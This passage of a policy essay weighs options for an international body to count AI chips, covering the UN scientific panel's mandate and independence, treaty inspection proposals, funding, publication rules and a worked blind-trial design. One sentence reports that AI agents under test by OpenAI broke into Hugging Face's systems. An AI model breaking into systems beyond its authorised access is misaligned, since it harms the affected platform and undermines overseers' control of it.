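The UN's scientific panel on AI would need a broader mandate to measure compute, though it seems a natural candidate because experts from the United States, China and Russia already sit on it. Under the resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members synthesise and analyse existing research. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they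 see a need. The resolution gives them no right to visit a data centre or to demand figures from a company or government. It also confines them to non-military uses of AI, so they could not count chips at military sites.

The panel works quickly. Its members first met in March 2026 and wrote the July report in about a month and a half, according to one of its co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa, in a United Nations transcript of the press briefing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September, announced the first brief, which dealt with AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them that summer. The panel could probably comment on a chip count every quarter, since it can assess an incident within months,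 but someone else would have to count the chips.

The International AI Safety Report is also an assessment. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now the UN panel's other co-chair, to lead it after a summit in November 2023. An international group of experts advises him. The report discusses trends in training compute, but its writers take the figures from published research and have no right to inspect anything.

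Government AI institutes come closer to measurement because their staff test models themselves. Some of them formed an international network in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Commission, but not China. The members have run joint tests of AI models but have not counted chips. Their access usually depends on agreements with developers. The European Commission is an exception because the EU's AI Act lets it ask developers of general-purpose models how much compute they used in training. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the network and similar forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

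| Body | Collects its own data | Right of access | Reports on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | None | Yes, from other researchers' estimates |
| International AI Safety Report | No | None | Yes, from published research |
| Network of government AI institutes | Yes, by testing models | None of its own, though some members have legal powers at home | No joint count |

### Is the UN panel independent?

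The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate, who called the panel and the annual conference attached to it a "significant overreach". The Inquirer reports that the United States also called the selection "nontransparent". Secretary-General António Guterres has said that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies. That review may have limited governments' influence over the selection, but it was unlikely to reassure a government that distrusts the UN.

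Other critics worry about the panel's ties to companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names one member who is a senior director at Google DeepMind and another who works at a Microsoft laboratory. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a research director at Meta and a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Ukraine said it was concerned about the Russian member's links to state institutions. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it has assessed.

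Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues more broadly that neither the report nor the panel's founding documents explain how the panel is independent of industry or states. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, adds that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice, however good the evidence is.

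The panel says its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel for content. Bengio said the panel avoids recommendations because they would politicise its work.

These are real safeguards, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures and does not say when a member must step aside. Britain asked the panel to publish rules on how it writes reports and handles disagreement. In a literature review, a company employee may bring expertise that is worth the risk, because other members can read the same papers. But a chip count would use confidential data. A Google employee who saw Microsoft's chip register would learn something valuable to her employer,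 and outsiders could not check whether her employer had influenced her. A compute body would therefore need stricter rules than the panel has.

### The bodies proposed for AI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, included a Coalition Technical Body in their 2025 draft treaty. Member states would gather their larger clusters into declared facilities, and the body would monitor those facilities and check for forbidden training. It could work only under a treaty, which would give it the right to enter the facilities and set the rules it would enforce.

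*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* describes an inspection system that Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari designed at Uppsala University. The system also assumes a treaty. It grew out of a two-day workshop in April 2026 and uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. Their monitoring network could start before a treaty, since its data sources do not depend on a limit.

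Under the more unusual part of the Uppsala design, certain anomalies in the computing data would trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. The researchers want this because, they note, states rarely demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. Automatic inspections would have to wait, though, because no government is likely to accept them before it has accepted a rule limiting compute.

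Haydn Belfield proposed an International AI Agency in 2025, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would monitor and help to harmonise national rules on frontier AI. A separate agreement would stop states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. The agency could exist before that agreement, as the IAEA did before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it would need national rules to certify, and it would deal mainly with regulation rather than the amount of compute.

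The Oxford report by Baker and colleagues describes equipment and methods more than an organisation. Engineers can develop and test these now in volunteers' data centres, but installing the equipment in a rival's data centres would require an agreement.

Interest in an institution of this kind is growing. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. Guterres noted their call to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Again, most of these tasks depend on there being rules to verify.

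The proposals therefore don't provide for a body to measure AI compute before the treaty. The closest model for such a body is the Group of Scientific Experts, which designed and tested the seismic network years before countries negotiated the test ban.

### Who should do the counting

Government experts can help a joint body get data, because a ministry has some reason to share it with an engineer it appointed. She can also explain what the figures mean, but she may defend the ministry's position, as scientists on both sides did for their governments in the seismic talks of 1959. Independent scientists are more credible to outsiders, but governments can ignore them, as whaling governments largely ignored the Committee of Three.

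The same dispute came up when diplomats negotiated the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and more influence over nominations, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed, according to the article, that the panel should be protected from big technology companies.

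A body that measures AI compute could have experts nominated by governments arrange access and count chips, while independent statisticians design the tests and calculate the errors. The government experts could still dispute definitions, but they could not evaluate their own work.

Choosing members means trading speed against coverage. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, and a body with only those two members could start soonest if both were willing. The halibut and Great Lakes commissions each had two members. However, neither the United States nor China makes most of the advanced chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands know more about chip production, and countries in the Gulf and South-East Asia host data centres that foreign companies own or use.

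Including every country would make the count more legitimate, but a committee of 190 states would be slow to reach agreement. It would also have too many members for mutual inspection. If n states all inspect each other, they need n(n − 1)/2 pairings, which is one for two states, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. This may be why Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 95% of the bilateral mechanisms in their data relied on states inspecting each other. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47% of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. Since more than half did not use them, a multilateral body does not automatically need its own inspectorate.

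The body would probably work best with about ten to fifteen member states that make, own or host large numbers of chips, and a procedure for others to join. The seismic experts started with a similar core and had members from both Cold War blocs. If China or the United States stayed out, the other members could still develop methods, but the two rivals would not be measuring compute together.

### Who supplies the data, and who pays

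A body can collect voluntary data within months, because no parliament has to pass a law. But volunteers differ from everyone else. If they report 4 million chips and the body believes they own 40% of the total, it will estimate a total of 10 million. If they really own 30%, the total is 13.3 million, and counting the volunteers' chips more carefully will not reveal the mistake.

Mandatory reporting would cover only the compute owners who comply, and governments would first have to impose it on their own companies. Those companies will resist if the data could reach competitors or regulators. It would be sensible to rely on volunteers while the body tests its methods, and to require national reporting before it publishes totals that negotiators might use.

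Company employees know how data centres work, and without any of them, inspectors would have to ask basic questions. Two proposals for the UN's scientific panel on AI suggest ways to use their knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would bar people with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The Global Digital Justice Forum, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*, would exclude industry-backed members but still consult companies.

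The stricter rule suits a chip count better. Companies would supply the data and could point out technical errors, but they would not vote on the result or see each other's figures.

A body that measures AI compute may struggle to match the salaries AI engineers can earn elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. The pay gap would matter far more if inspectors had to work out what the chips were computing than if they only counted them, because counting chips mostly requires auditors, electrical engineers and statisticians.

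The UN panel's funding shows how a body can start without a treaty. The resolution provides support "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary donations, which the UN must disclose. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed to the first report. This kind of funding can be arranged quickly, but it can also end suddenly. Europe's acid rain programme needed a binding protocol because voluntary contributions fell short. Compulsory contributions are steadier, but they need formal consent. That may be hard to get, since the United States has objected to the cost of a far less ambitious group on nuclear disarmament.

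No one has published a budget for a joint compute count. The seismic data centre in Virginia cost about $30 million a year, and a compute body that began with a few volunteered sites would need much less. Its founding states could promise fixed shares of the budget for five years, with none paying more than a third. Companies whose chips it counts should not pay, because their money would make even an honest result look bought.

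### What the body should publish

Owners have good reasons to keep site data secret, including the risk that it would help saboteurs or competitors. Governments may also be more candid in a confidential report. But secrecy lets mistakes go uncorrected, as it did when the United States overestimated the number of Soviet earthquakes for years. Most countries would also have to trust those that had seen the figures.

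The body could publish national totals for each type of chip, along with its method and errors, and keep the details of each site confidential. If a country has only one large data centre, its national total would reveal that site's total, so the body would have to combine it with the totals of neighbouring countries.

Disagreement among a body's members is hard to handle. The UN panel publishes what its members broadly agree on, and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. This approach is defensible for describing risks, but it can bias numerical estimates. If three teams estimate that a country has 8, 10 and 13 million chips, they can all agree that it has at least 8 million. Readers who take 8 million as the best estimate will usually be too low.

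Requiring full consensus also gives each member a veto. The seismic group used it anyway because it can keep a suspicious government involved. Other bodies record dissent. The UK government says the earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report highlights areas of both consensus and dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests letting an advisory council review the UN panel's report and add footnotes.

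A compute body would do well to let a government that disputes its total add a footnote with its own figure and reasons, without being able to stop publication. Governments would still quote whichever number they preferred, but readers could see how far apart the numbers were, and whether they differed because of definitions or because one count left out a building.

### How long it should last and what it may change

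A fixed term makes a body easier to accept, since a government that regrets joining can wait for it to end. It also forces members to ask whether the work is still useful. The UN panel could face a similar review, since the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it in the session that begins in September 2027. That is less than two years after the panel's members started, and before their terms end in February 2029.

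The case for a permanent body is stronger when its job is to count compute. Its figures become more useful as the series grows longer, and after the experts of 1958 went home, nobody was left to correct their estimate. The body could have a public review every three years and continue unless its members voted to close it. Governments would then have to decide to end the count, instead of letting it lapse during a dispute about something else.

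Once a limit depends on the units used to measure compute, the power to revise them is political as well as technical. Experts can correct a bad unit quickly, while governments may spend years defending one that suits them, as they did with the blue whale unit. But if a new formula would put a government over its limit, that government would reasonably want a say.

Before any limit exists, the experts could change the units of measurement on their own, provided they also recalculated the earlier totals. Once a limit applied, they would propose changes and governments would vote on them. The Montreal Protocol's rule for adjustments lets a qualified majority bind every party, so using it here would prevent a single state from blocking a correction.

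Governments should always set the thresholds. If the body's experts chose a threshold, governments that disliked it would soon distrust the body's compute measurements as well.

### An illustration of how the work could begin

Suppose a dozen states, including the United States and China, agree to try a joint count and commit to nothing more. Companies on each side volunteer ten commercial data centres. The timetable and cut-off values below are invented. Participants should choose their own before they see any results, because otherwise each government will be tempted to call the trial a success or a failure depending on what it revealed.

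| Step | Months | Result that would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Agree definitions | 1–6 | Two teams given the same equipment lists still reach totals more than 2% apart |
| Count volunteered sites by two methods | 7–12 | One side offers no sites, or the methods differ by more than 25% and nobody can explain why |
| Run a blind trial | 13–18 | The teams miss more than 3 of 30 false registers, or raise more than 3 false alarms in 30 honest ones |
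| Publish the error | 19–21 | A government blocks publication, or the joint count is no more accurate than public estimates |
| Issue regular totals | From 24 | Reports come out more than four months late, or a government uses the data against the sites that supplied it |

The experts define which processors count as AI chips, whether a chip in a warehouse counts as installed, and how to record a chip that an American company owns in Malaysia and rents to a customer in Japan. They can leave comparisons between chip types for later. Two teams then apply the definitions to the same set of made-up equipment lists. The lists are complete, so any difference between the teams' totals comes from the rules. If the totals differ, visiting real sites will only add to the confusion.

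Two teams estimate the number of chips at each site by different methods. One checks a sample of servers against the owner's register. The other works from electricity use, without seeing the first team's result. Suppose the register lists 20,000 H100s and the site draws 34 megawatts at its peak. At 1.56 kilowatts per chip, including its share of all other equipment, that is enough power for about 21,800 chips, 9% more than the register lists. The owner may have an inefficient cooling system or 1,800 undeclared chips, and the teams would visit again to find out which. If they can explain the gap, they can use what they learn to correct the power method. If they cannot explain a large gap even where the owner cooperates, they could not expect to do so where the owner does not.

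Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the teams next need a **blind trial** at sites where somebody knows the true count. An organiser whom both sides trust makes a full inventory of the 20 sites and then runs three rounds of counting. In each round, the organiser secretly picks half the owners to give the teams a false register.

Some false registers list servers that do not exist, which inspectors can catch by sampling the entries. Others leave out a tenth of the servers, and no check that starts from the register will find them. Inspectors have to choose machines on the floor and look for them in the register. With 30 machines chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one that is missing from the register is:

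1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Three rounds give 30 false registers and 30 honest ones. If the teams catch all 30 false registers, the result shows with 95% confidence only that their true detection rate is above about 90%, because teams with a 90% detection rate would catch all 30 just under 5% of the time (0.9³⁰). Catching ten out of ten would show only that the rate is above about 74%. Raising no false alarms on the 30 honest registers would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%.

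That rate would matter a lot in regular use. If 10 of 500 sites hid chips and the teams caught 90% of them, they would find 9 of the 10, but with a false-alarm rate of 10% they would also suspect 49 honest owners. A second visit by a different team would reduce this to about 8 real cases and 5 false ones, if the two teams' mistakes were unrelated. The automatic inspections in the Uppsala design would therefore need a trial of this kind before they came into use.

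The report on the trial has to separate random errors from shared ones. If 100 equally large sites each have an unrelated error of about 10%, the errors mostly cancel out and the total is off by only about 1%. But if the teams assumed too little electricity per chip at every site, the total is off by the same percentage as each site's estimate. The body should also publish its failures, including the false registers the teams missed.

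Negotiators can then judge whether the count is accurate enough. If one country appears to have five times as much compute as another and each total could be off by up to 20%, the true ratio could be between 3.3 and 7.5. With errors of up to 5%, it would be between 4.5 and 5.5. A joint count no more accurate than outsiders' existing estimates would not justify the access that governments and companies had given the body.

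**Regular totals.** The trial covers only volunteered sites, so governments would have to collect data from every large owner. The body would publish totals each quarter, ideally within a month, and compare them with factory output. A gap between chips made and chips found is normal at first, but if it keeps growing, owners are probably hiding chips or the definitions no longer fit the market. The limit on lateness is four months because the figures go out of date quickly.

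The last reason to stop is political. If American officials used the registers to trace smuggled chips, or if either side used the site list to plan sabotage, owners would start giving false answers. The body could keep publishing totals for some time, and they would look as precise as before.
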